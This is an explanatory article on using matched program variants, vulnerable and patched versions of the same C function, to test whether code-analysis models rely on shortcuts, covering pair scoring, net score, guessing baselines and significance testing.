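# Matched program variants as a test for shortcut reliance in code-analysis models

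## What matched program variants are meant to show

Matched program variants are versions of the same program that differ in one chosen respect. Researchers use them to find out what an AI model's judgement about code depends on. They might show a model a program with a security flaw and then the same program without it. Or they might rename a variable, which leaves the flaw in place, and check whether the answer stays the same. An ordinary test score cannot show what the model relies on, because a model can classify thousands of programs correctly using features that merely tend to accompany flaws. Most of the evidence comes from vulnerability detection in C and C++, where programmers manage memory largely by hand, and the findings may not carry over to other languages or other kinds of judgement.

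### What a code-analysis model does

A code-analysis model reads program code and makes a judgement about it. The most studied judgement is whether the code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Developers repair a vulnerability by writing a patch, which is a change to the code, and save it as a commit, a recorded step in the project's history. Many vulnerabilities have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies a specific known vulnerability. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies the general kind of flaw. For example, CWE-121 is an overflow of a buffer on the stack, the area of memory where functions keep their local variables.

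Dataset builders use these records to create training data. They find commits that fixed vulnerabilities, label the pre-fix versions of the functions "vulnerable", and add other functions labelled "non-vulnerable". Researchers then often fine-tune a model, which means taking one already trained on large amounts of text and code and training it further on the labelled functions. Other studies skip fine-tuning and ask a general-purpose language model whether a function is vulnerable.

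*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers published in leading software engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the model had to decide whether a single function, seen in isolation, contained a security flaw. The usual score is accuracy or F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags.

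### Why a high score does not show how the model got there

Test functions normally come from the same collection as the training functions, so any pattern the collection process left in one set is likely to be in the other. A model that learns such a pattern can score as well as a model that finds flaws.

Risse and colleagues had reason to suspect that models were relying on shortcuts. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that three popular datasets label vulnerable. They judged 151 of these to be the real source of a vulnerability, but the function's own code was not enough to establish this for any of them. One function, for example, crashes if its caller supplies zero as a divisor, and whether that can happen depends on code elsewhere in the program. Yet the best published F1 on one of the datasets, BigVul, was 96.46%. Risse and colleagues then trained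 a simple classifier on word counts alone, with no access to the order or structure of the code, and obtained results comparable to those of the leading models. This shows that a method that cannot follow what a program does can score well on these datasets, though it does not prove that the leading models count words.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found that some buffer sizes occurred almost only in the harmless snippets of a dataset of 39,757 code snippets related to buffer errors, 26% of which were labeled "vulnerable". The harmless snippets contained 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 and 96 of the 100 buffers of size 1,024, although neither size makes a copy safe. A neural network called VulDeePecker, trained on this dataset, gave much of its weight to brackets, commas and placeholders for integers. At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, a linear classifier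 using only short runs of tokens caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for the network.

This kind of rule is usually called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. For code analysis, it is more useful to define a shortcut narrowly, as a rule that predicts the label in a dataset without depending on the property the label describes. A cue is the feature of the code that a shortcut uses, such as length, a name or a familiar check. In the buffer dataset, the size 32 is a cue, and "size 32 means harmless" is a shortcut.

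A cue can also be as broad as the type of code. If most known vulnerabilities in a dataset are in functions that parse network packets, a model can score well by flagging packet parsers. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in five fine-tuned language models by changing the harmless half of the data. Models trained without written-out reasoning scored well when the harmless functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones. When the harmless functions were patched versions of the vulnerable ones, the same kind of training led to many false alarms.

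### A buffer copy with and without a check

A short C function that copies `len` bytes from `src` into a 64-byte buffer can show what a matched pair controls for.

```c
void store_name(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char name[64];
    memcpy(name, src, len);
    save(name, len);
}
```

Suppose `src` and `len` come from a network message, the message really contains `len` bytes, and no earlier code limits `len`. If a sender sets `len` to 200, the call to `memcpy` writes 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever is stored there. The matched version rejects such a message.

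```c
void store_name(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char name[64];
    if (len > 64)
        return;
    memcpy(name, src, len);
    save(name, len);
}
```

The version with the flaw is the positive variant and the other is the negative variant. The assumption about earlier code matters for the reason Risse and colleagues gave. If every caller already limited `len` to 64, both versions would be safe and the correct answer would be the same for both.

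| Feature of the code | Positive variant | Negative variant |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the body | 3 | 5 |
| `if` statements | 0 | 1 |
| Early exits | 0 | 1 |
| Uses of the number 64 | 1 | 2 |
| Function and variable names | same | same |
| Call to `memcpy` | same | same |
| Size of the buffer | same | same |
| Type of code (storing outside data) | same | same |

The lower half of the table shows how a matched pair exposes shortcuts. A model that flags every function that contains `memcpy`, or every function that handles outside data, must give both variants the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The same model might score very well on an ordinary test set.

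Cues in the upper half are harder to rule out because they change together with the flaw. The rule "functions with an `if` before the copy are safe" gives the right answer for both variants, although it never compares the limit with the size of the buffer. A rule that treats longer functions as more dangerous pushes a model towards reversing the two answers. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some models do use length as a cue. A correct pair is therefore evidence against shortcuts based on what the two variants share, but weak evidence or none against shortcuts based on what differs between them.

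### The two expectations

Studies with matched variants rest on two expectations, which Risse and Böhme (2023) formalize in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. Let *c* be a piece of code and *t* an edit that turns it into *t(c)*. Let *g* give the true label, 1 for vulnerable code and 0 otherwise, and *f* the model's answer.

- A label-preserving edit leaves the truth alone, so *g(t(c)) = g(c)*. The answer should stay the same: *f(t(c)) = f(c)*.
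- A label-flipping edit adds or removes the flaw, so *g(t(c)) ≠ g(c)*. The answer should reverse: *f(t(c)) ≠ f(c)*.

Renaming `name` to `tmp` in the example is label-preserving, and so is adding a comment. Adding `if (len > 64) return;` is label-flipping. The classification depends on the edit's effect on the flaw, not its size or appearance. The line `if (len > 640) return;` looks almost identical, but adding it to the positive variant preserves the label because it still lets a 200-byte message through.

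Risse and Böhme require correct answers in addition to the two equations. A model that calls the positive variant safe and the negative variant flawed would still satisfy the equations, because its answer does reverse.

A bad model can easily meet either expectation alone. The table below compares the answers from two very simple rules with the correct answers for four versions of the function.

| Version | Truth | Rule A: always answer "flawed" | Rule B: answer "safe" if any `if` comes before the copy |
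|---|---|---|---|
| No check | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| No check, `name` renamed | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| `if (len > 64) return;` | safe | flawed | safe |
| `if (len > 640) return;` | flawed | flawed | safe |

No label-preserving edit changes Rule A's answer, and that answer is correct on the three flawed versions, so only the label-flipping edit reveals its flaw. Rule B answers correctly after both the label-flipping edit and the renaming. A study that used only those two edits would therefore miss Rule B's flaw, which the useless check in the last row reveals.

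Label-preserving edits can therefore reveal reliance only on the cues they change. Renaming variables tests whether a model relies on names, but not whether it relies on the presence of a check, as in Rule B. To catch Rule B, someone has to suspect it first and then write a variant that contains the check but still has the flaw.

Developers can even put something close to Rule B in a model's instructions deliberately. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which describes a reasoning model for vulnerability detection, includes human-written guidance for different kinds of flaw. The guidance for stack overflows is to check both the lower and upper bounds and to "recognize the addition of a condition of data size as a fix". This is sensible for most real patches, but a model that followed it literally would also clear the version that tests for 640.

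### Where the idea comes from

Linguists have long compared minimal pairs, words that differ in a single sound, to learn which sounds matter in a language. Software researchers compared flawed and repaired programs well before language models existed. In 2004, Zitser, Lippmann and Leek took 14 buffer overflows from widely used internet server software and built two small programs for each, one with the overflow and one with the patch (*Testing Static Analysis Tools Using Exploitable Buffer Overflows From Open Source Code*). Two of the overflows came from a `memcpy` with an unchecked size argument, the same flaw as in `store_name`. They tested five static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, on both versions.

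The two tools that detected the most overflows found 87% and 57% of them, but each also had a false alarm rate of about 50% on the patched code. Zitser and colleagues argued that the important measure is how often a tool that flags the flawed program does not flag the repaired one, since developers will not use a tool that keeps reporting an error they have already fixed. Another tool, ARCHER, reported an overflow only if the code contained at least one bounds check for that buffer, on the assumption that programmers leave out only the checks they do not need. ARCHER would therefore not report the unchecked copy in `store_name`. The presence of a check can thus make a tool more or less likely to report an overflow, even when people wrote the tool's rules by hand.

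The current form of the method owes more to research on language processing, where two projects developed it at about the same time. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) wanted to define the "spurious" patterns that models are often said to rely on. Statistics alone does not provide a definition, because a model in training has reason to use any feature that predicts the label. The paper therefore uses a causal definition, under which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. The researchers paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The resulting dataset, called counterfactually augmented data, contains both the original reviews and their label-flipping revisions.

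One neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones. The same kind of network trained on revised reviews scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals. Training on both sets raised accuracy to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revisions. Film genre helps to explain the gain. In the original data, genre helped to predict whether a review was favourable, but it no longer did once each review had a revision about the same film with the opposite verdict. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost much less accuracy on the revised reviews.

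Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used similar edits for testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a small group of items that experts make by slightly changing one original test item, usually so that the correct answer changes. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model answers every item correctly. On a task about pairs of images, a leading model scored 76.4% on the original test, 61.1% on the edited items and 30.1% on contrast consistency. On film reviews, people scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, so the edited items were not simply harder.

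Gardner and colleagues also stated that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power," a limit that applies equally to code. A failure shows that a model's rule is wrong near the original item, but a success cannot show that the rule is right, because nobody can write every possible variant. Rule B, for example, passes until someone thinks of the number 640.

Matched variants are easier to produce for code than for text. Kaushik and colleagues paid for every revision, and each review took a worker about five minutes. In software, developers have already written thousands of label-flipping edits while fixing vulnerabilities, and a script can rename variables or insert comments in almost no time. Risse and Böhme used both sources, with 11 kinds of automatic label-preserving edit and a collection of C functions before and after their patches. PrimeVul, now the best-known paired benchmark,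 also relies on patches, and several others have followed it, as Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) recount in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*.

The crowd workers had instructions to change only what the new label required, whereas a developer fixing a vulnerability may also add error messages, rename things or tidy the surrounding code in the same commit. Each of those extra changes gives a model another way to tell the two versions apart without finding the flaw.

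## How a pair is scored, and what a guessing model would get

Most paired studies show a model one variant at a time and ask for a yes-or-no verdict on each, so a pair has four possible outcomes. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PrimeVul, gave the four outcomes their usual abbreviations. The last column of the table applies these abbreviations to `store_name`.

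| Outcome | Positive variant | Negative variant | What the model does with `store_name` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct (P-C) | flagged | cleared | Reports the unchecked copy and accepts the version with the check |
| Both-flagged (P-V) | flagged | flagged | Reports an overflow with or without the check |
| Both-cleared (P-B) | cleared | cleared | Misses the overflow |
| Reversed (P-R) | cleared | flagged | Accepts the unchecked copy and objects to the version with the check |

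V means the model called both variants vulnerable, and B means it called both benign. The main score reported is usually pair-correct, the share of pairs with both verdicts right. A pair-correct of 13% or 25% is hard to interpret unless we know what a model would score without reading the code.

### A model that guesses

Suppose a model flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the function contains. Its two verdicts on a pair are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

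- both-flagged: *P-V = p²*
- both-cleared: *P-B = (1 − p)²*
- pair-correct: *P-C = p(1 − p)*
- reversed: *P-R = (1 − p)p*, the same number as pair-correct

Cichoń and Dmitruk use this guesser as their null model, the reference against which they judge real models. It flags a share *p* of the positive variants, so its recall is *p*. Half of the functions it flags are positive (vulnerable) variants, so its precision is ½. Its F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is therefore *2p/(1 + 2p)*.

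| *p* | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 18.75% | 6.25% | 56.25% | 18.75% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 18.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 18.75% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.67 |

A model that flags every program gets an F1 of 0.67 but no correct pairs. Deciding by coin toss gives a lower F1, because a guesser's F1 rises as it flags more programs, but it gives the highest pair-correct score that this kind of guesser can reach.

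The 0.67 figure holds only where half of the functions are vulnerable, as in any set of complete pairs. PrimeVul's full test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones. A model that flags every function in that set gets an F1 of 0.05, and one that flags none gets an accuracy of 97.3%. F1 scores from a full dataset and from pairs are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

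### Net score

At every value of *p*, the guesser reverses as many pairs as it gets right. Subtracting one share from the other removes what guessing contributes:

*net score = P-C − P-R*

The net score is zero for any model whose answers do not depend on which variant it is given, and 100% for a model that gets every pair right. A negative value means the model tends to prefer the flawed version.

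The same quantity is available from ordinary function-level measures. Recall, *R*, is the share of positive variants that the model flags, so *R = P-C + P-V*. The false-positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of negative variants that it flags, so *FPR = P-V + P-R*. The both-flagged pairs cancel in the subtraction, which leaves *net score = R − FPR*. Three more identities follow for a balanced set of pairs:

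- *flag rate = (R + FPR)/2*
- *accuracy = (R + 1 − FPR)/2 = (1 + net score)/2*
- *F1 = 2R/(1 + R + FPR)*

The last one comes from counting. In *n* pairs there are *nR* correct flags, *n × FPR* false alarms and *n(1 − R)* missed flaws, and F1 is twice the correct flags divided by twice the correct flags plus both kinds of error. Recall is also equal to the flag rate plus half the net score. If *p* now stands for a real model's flag rate, F1 can be written another way:

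*F1 = (2p + net score)/(1 + 2p)*

The first part of this, *2p/(1 + 2p)*, is what the guesser would get at the same flag rate. The net score adds only the rest, which the denominator makes smaller as the flag rate rises.

Results from Ding and colleagues show how much this matters. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the PrimeVul pairs, once with two worked examples in the prompt and once with a request to reason step by step. They published the share of pairs in each of the four outcomes, and the other columns below are calculated from those shares.

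| Model and prompt | P-C | Flag rate | Net score | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.7% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 51.5% | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 6.2% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 50.4% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.1% | 75.1% | 3.4% | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 12.9% | 64.9% | 4.6% | 52.3% | 0.58 |

With two examples, GPT-4 has more than twice the F1 of GPT-3.5, although their net scores differ by less than half a point. Nearly all of the F1 gap comes from GPT-4 flagging four times as many functions. A guesser with GPT-4's flag rate would have an F1 of 0.60, so telling the variants apart added about 0.01 to GPT-4's F1. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its pair-correct, net score and accuracy, but lowered its F1 because it flagged fewer functions. The same pattern held across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, where Cichoń and Dmitruk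 found a rank correlation of +0.86 between F1 and the both-flagged share, and only +0.16 between F1 and pair-correct.

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) deliberately measures the flag rate, rescaled as a Directional Failure Index. The index is recall minus the true-negative rate, which is the share of negative variants that the model clears. Since the true-negative rate is *1 − FPR*, the index equals *R + FPR − 1*, or *2 × flag rate − 1*. The net score is the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, while the index depends only on their sum. A model with a net score of zero can have any flag rate, so the two numbers measure different things.

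On Linux kernel vulnerabilities from before 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had an index of +94.8 points and GPT-4.1-mini had an index of −85.5. DeepSeek-R1 flagged about 97% of the functions and GPT-4.1-mini about 7%, but both were right about half the time, so this difference does not show up in their accuracy.

The conversion to a flag rate works only if the model always gives a verdict. Qwen3-4B gave no verdict for 63% of the functions in the same test, and Zibaeirad and Vieira count a missing verdict as an error. Qwen3-4B's index of −26.9 would convert to a flag rate of 37%, but the model flagged fewer than 1% of the vulnerable functions.

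### What only the joint outcomes show

Accuracy on balanced pairs is just the net score on another scale, but pairing still helps, partly through the choice of negative examples. For example, the packet-parser shortcut has an accuracy of exactly 50% when the harmless functions are repaired versions of the same parsers. Once those functions are collected, though, anyone can compute accuracy, recall and the net score without knowing which functions are paired.

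The other part depends on the pairing. The rates of the four outcomes contain three independent numbers, and recall and the false-positive rate give only two of them. The third is how often the model splits a pair, meaning that it gives the two variants different verdicts. The table shows two invented models that get the same result on every function-level score.

| | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Recall | False-positive rate | Net score | F1 |
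|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 0.57 |
| Model Y | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 0.57 |

Model X rarely splits a pair but is always right when it does. Model Y splits half of the pairs and is right about 60% of those. Model Y's pair-correct share is three times as high, but a developer would have more reason to trust a split verdict from Model X. With this recall and false-positive rate, pair-correct could be anything from 10% to 50%, so it is hard to interpret without the reversed share. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend publishing all four shares together with the net score.

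### Did GPT-4 do worse than a coin?

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 12.94% of the PrimeVul pairs right, while a random guesser got 22.70%. Ding and colleagues concluded that the performance was "actually no better than a random guess", though on the pair-correct score alone it looks much worse than random guessing.

GPT-4 scores higher than the random guesser once reversed pairs are subtracted from correct ones. PrimeVul's test set has 564 pairs, so the published percentages correspond to 73 correct pairs and 47 reversed ones for GPT-4. It gave the same verdict twice on the other 444. When its verdicts differed, it was right 61% of the time, and coin flips would split 120 pairs at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time. The random guesser had 128 correct pairs and 139 reversed ones, so its net score was slightly below zero. GPT-4's net score of 4.6% is poor for a tool meant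 to find vulnerabilities, but the evidence favours some sensitivity to the patch over pure guessing. As with Rule B, GPT-4 may be responding only to added checks.

A coin flip is the wrong baseline because it gives the two variants different verdicts in half of all pairs, while GPT-4 did so in 21%. Giving the guesser GPT-4's own flag rate of 64.9% only lowers its expected pair-correct rate from 25% to 22.8%. Both baselines treat the two verdicts as independent, but the variants in a PrimeVul pair share at least 80% of their text, and a model that bases its verdict mostly on the shared text will tend to give both variants the same one.

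A small change to the null model allows for this. Let each pair have its own probability *q* of a flag, which depends only on what the variants share, and let *p* be the average of *q* over all pairs. The expected pair-correct is then the average of *q(1 − q)*, which works out as

*P-C = P-R = p(1 − p) − variance of q*

The both-flagged and both-cleared shares each grow by the variance of *q*. For GPT-4, both exceed the simple guesser's values by about 12 percentage points. In the extreme case, *q* is always 0 or 1 and the model never splits a pair. The rule "flag every packet parser" is an example, and its pair-correct and net score are both zero. Tossing a coin would score 25% on pair-correct, higher than 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, although its answers are no more informative than the rule's.

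The net score is zero under both versions of the null model. The fair baseline for pair-correct is half the share of pairs whose two programs the tested model labels differently. For GPT-4, that baseline is 10.6%, and its actual score was 12.9%.

### Ranking the two variants

When a model judges each variant separately, it has to respond to the difference between them strongly enough to call one "safe" and the other "flawed". Ranking doesn't require the answers to differ. The researcher takes a numerical vulnerability score for each variant, such as the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes", and checks which variant scores higher. PairRank is the percentage of pairs in which the positive variant scores higher, with ties counting as half. A guessing model would get 50%.

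Ranking the two variants of a pair correctly is easier than classifying both correctly. Suppose a model gives the variants of one pair scores of 0.90 and 0.80, and those of another pair 0.30 and 0.20, with the positive variant higher each time. Its PairRank is 100%. But if it flags everything above 0.5, it flags both variants of the first pair and neither of the second, so its pair-correct is zero. A different threshold could get one pair right, but no single threshold gets both pairs right. Such a model could help someone compare two versions of a function, but it would be a bad guide to which functions in a project need attention.

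Ding and colleagues also proposed the Vulnerability Detection Score, which is the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when its decision threshold is set so that it flags at most 0.5% of harmless functions. Models they had fine-tuned on PrimeVul missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions.

If a model gives only yes-or-no verdicts, a pair is tied when both variants are flagged or both are cleared. PairRank is then pair-correct plus half of the ties, which equals *(1 + net score)/2*, the same as accuracy. GPT-4's verdicts on PrimeVul give a PairRank of 52.3%. A finer score would break the ties, and depending on how they broke, GPT-4's PairRank could be anywhere from 12.9% to 91.7%. But finer scores are not always more informative. When Cichoń and Dmitruk used the probability of "yes" in six open models, it ranked between 45% and 55% of pairs correctly.

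### Showing both variants at once

A third format puts both variants into one prompt, so the model can see exactly what changed and only has to work out which version is vulnerable. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of 26 language models on programming tasks, used this format for 200 PrimeVul pairs. It asked for a label for each version, so the models could still flag or clear both. It also tested them on 200 single PrimeVul functions, about half of them vulnerable.

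| Model | Accuracy, single functions | Recall, single functions | P-C, both shown | P-V | P-B | P-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.8% | 62.2% | 90.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 18.0% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 92.9% | 25.6% | 72.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | 73.4% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 79.3% | 7.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8% | 9.3% | 13.0% | 1.8% | 37.4% | 47.9% |

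When shown both versions together, GPT-4.1 has a net score of 83.8%, equivalent to an accuracy of 92%. Its accuracy on single functions was 60%. The two tests used different samples, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but sampling alone seems unlikely to produce one that large. The format also changes how often models label code as vulnerable. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 73% of the vulnerable functions when they were shown alone, but labeled both versions safe in 79% of the pairs. It had a higher accuracy than GPT-4.1 on single functions and a far lower pair-correct score.

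GPT-3.5 reversed almost four times as many pairs as it got right. This may reflect the main weakness of the format, position bias, where a model favours the first or second version regardless of the code. A model that always blamed the first version would get every pair right if the flawed version always came first, and every pair wrong if it always came second. Gao and colleagues describe the paired test but do not give the order of the versions. If they randomised it, position bias would produce about as many correct pairs as reversed ones, so something in the code must have misled GPT-3.5. If they did not, position bias alone could explain the result.

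*TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a function before and after a security fix, in random order, and requires the answer "A" or "B", so the model cannot treat both versions alike. The basic prompt asks which version the model prefers, without mentioning security, and a second prompt asks which is more secure. The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the repaired version, so guessing gives 0.5.

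On 500 C and C++ pairs with the basic prompt, 14 models scored from 0.48 (Mistral Large 2512) to 0.88 (GLM-5). Scores on 500 Java pairs were similar, from 0.49 to 0.85. Mentioning security in the prompt raised the average score by 0.02 for C and C++ and by 0.03 for Java, but Codestral 2508, a coding model, fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on the C and C++ pairs. Most of these models tend to prefer repaired code even when the prompt doesn't mention security. The cue may again be an added check, which is easy to notice when the two versions are compared directly.

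Randomising the order stops a position habit from biasing the average score, but the habit still affects individual answers. A model that can identify the secure program in 30% of pairs and answers "A" for the rest would score 0.65. A model with a mild preference for secure code across all pairs could get the same score. Asking about every pair in both orders would separate them, because the first model would answer "A" both times, and so choose different programs, on the remaining 70% of pairs.

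Damie and colleagues defend the format as a minimum requirement, arguing that a model that cannot pick out the secure version when shown both is unlikely to write secure code by itself. That is plausible, but work on machine translation gives a reason for caution. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) examined tests that check whether a translation system rates a correct sentence as more probable than a slightly altered, wrong one. They found that these tests can indicate errors the system does not make when it translates freely, partly because people usually write the test sentences, and a system may never produce anything like them. They recommended building the pairs from machine-generated text instead.

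A forced choice can also overstate how well a model judges one function at a time. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the repaired C or C++ function 65% of the time in TOSSS, and 66% when the prompt mentioned security. When Cichoń and Dmitruk asked it for separate verdicts on a different collection of C and C++ pairs, its net score was 2.6%, equivalent to choosing correctly 51% of the time. It flagged both versions in two-thirds of the pairs.

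## Sampling error, sample size and comparisons between models

A net score of 4.6% on 564 pairs could come from a real ability or from a lucky selection of pairs. Another 564 pairs would give a different number, and many models also change some of their answers when asked twice about the same code.

### McNemar's test

In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two yes-or-no measurements of the same items. For matched variants, the two measurements are the model's verdicts on the positive and the negative variant. A pair with two identical verdicts does not indicate which variant the model finds more suspicious, so the test uses only the discordant pairs, where the verdicts differ. Let *b* be the number of correct pairs and *c* the number of reversed ones. If the verdicts did not depend on which variant the model saw, each discordant pair would be equally likely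 to fall either way. The difference *b − c* would then average zero, with a standard deviation of *√(b + c)*, which gives the test statistic

*z = (b − c)/√(b + c)*

By chance alone, *z* falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 73 pairs correct and 47 reversed, so *z* is 26/√120, or about 2.4.

This approximation is rough when there are few discordant pairs, so researchers calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. The table gives exact-test results for all five GPT set-ups that Ding and colleagues tried, including a GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on part of PrimeVul. The *p*-value is the probability that coin tosses would divide the discordant pairs at least as unevenly as they were actually divided.

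| Set-up | Correct | Reversed | Net score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 73 | 47 | 4.6% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 29 | 10 | 3.4% | 0.003 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 32 | 15 | 3.0% | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 35 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 7 | 14 | −1.2% | 0.19 |

An ordinary test of GPT-4's 73 correct pairs against the random guesser's 128 would give a *z* of about −4.3, but that mostly reflects how rarely GPT-4 gives the two members of a pair different labels.

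The table contains five tests, and each additional test makes it more likely that at least one is significant by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. Only GPT-4 with two examples passes, so the step-by-step result is modest evidence by itself. The two-example prompt had the lower net score, but it gives stronger evidence that GPT-4 responds to patches, because the model was right in 29 of 39 discordant pairs.

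A statistically significant net score can also be small. The 95% interval for GPT-4's step-by-step net score runs from 0.8% to 8.4%, and even the upper end corresponds to an accuracy of only 54%. With 100,000 pairs and the same share of discordant pairs, a model that is right 50.25% of the time would have a net score of 0.5% and a *z* of 3.4.

The same test can compare two models, where *b* counts the pairs that only the first model gets right and *c* counts those that only the second gets right. It can also compare one model under two conditions, as in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), which tested models with different kinds of surrounding code on the functions that both settings shared.

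### The bootstrap, and pairs that belong together

McNemar's test works on counts of right and wrong answers. The paired bootstrap gives an interval for almost any score, including F1. To compare two models on 564 pairs, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Draw 564 pairs at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep both variants of each drawn pair together, along with both models' verdicts on them.
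3. Calculate the difference between the two models' scores on this draw.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

If the interval for the difference between two models' scores excludes zero, the data distinguish the models. Scoring both models on the same draws usually narrows this interval, because a pair that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model evaluation, calculates that this cuts the variance by a third when the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items, because a standard formula is sufficient.

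Both methods assume that the pairs are independent, and security fixes often break that assumption. In older datasets, Ding and colleagues found commits that repair the same vulnerability in several functions in the same way. Suppose a commit adds the `len` check to ten near-copies of `store_name`. A model that responds to the check gets all ten pairs right, but they provide little more evidence than one pair would. Listing every PrimeVul pair twice would raise GPT-4's *z* from 2.4 to 3.4 without adding any information.

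Drawing whole commits or whole projects in step 1 fixes this, because related pairs then enter or leave the sample together. Miller gives an equivalent formula for clustered standard errors. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.10 times on another reading test. GPT-4's *z* of 2.4 would no longer be significant if clustering raised the standard error by just over a fifth. Clustering by commit should matter little in PrimeVul, whose 6,968 vulnerable functions come from 6,827 commits. Clustering by project could matter more, because there are only 755 projects, with about nine vulnerable functions each on average.

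Resampling cannot make up for a narrow choice of projects. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) collected 263 fix pairs from 200 recent CVEs, all in Linux or Chromium. Resampling whole CVEs accounts for fixes that touch several functions, but two projects are too few to resample, so the interval applies only to code like that in Linux and Chromium.

Edited copies of one program also form a cluster, so resampling should keep, for example, seven renamed versions of one C function together. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with questions about AI behaviour, resampling whole questions so that each one's six paraphrases stayed together.

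### How many pairs a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Let *δ* be the difference in pair-correct between two models, and *D* the share of pairs that exactly one of them gets right. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent pairs needed is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²)/δ²*

| Difference in pair-correct | Models disagree on 15% of pairs | on 20% | on 30% |
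|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1,300 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 0.05 | 460 | 620 | 930 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 150 | 230 |

A disagreement of 15% is plausible for current scores. Suppose one model gets 18% of pairs right and the other 15%. They would disagree on 3% of pairs if the stronger model also got right every pair the weaker one did, and on about 28% if their successes were unrelated. Miller uses a more general version of the formula and gets a similar figure, about 1,000 questions for a difference of 0.03.

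With 200 pairs and the same 15% disagreement, a real difference of 0.03 would reach significance only about one time in five. To be significant, the observed difference would have to be at least 0.054, nearly twice the true one. Significant differences from small benchmarks therefore tend to be larger than the true ones.

Most paired benchmarks are too small for such comparisons. After removing exact duplicates, Cichoń and Dmitruk counted 435 pairs in PrimeVul's test split, 578 in PairVul, 808 in JitVul, 1,146 in VulnPatchPairs and 33 in SecLLMHolmes, and they scored at most 200 from each. If two models disagree on 15% of SecLLMHolmes's 33 pairs, they disagree on about five. Even if one model were right on all five, the exact *p*-value would be 0.06.

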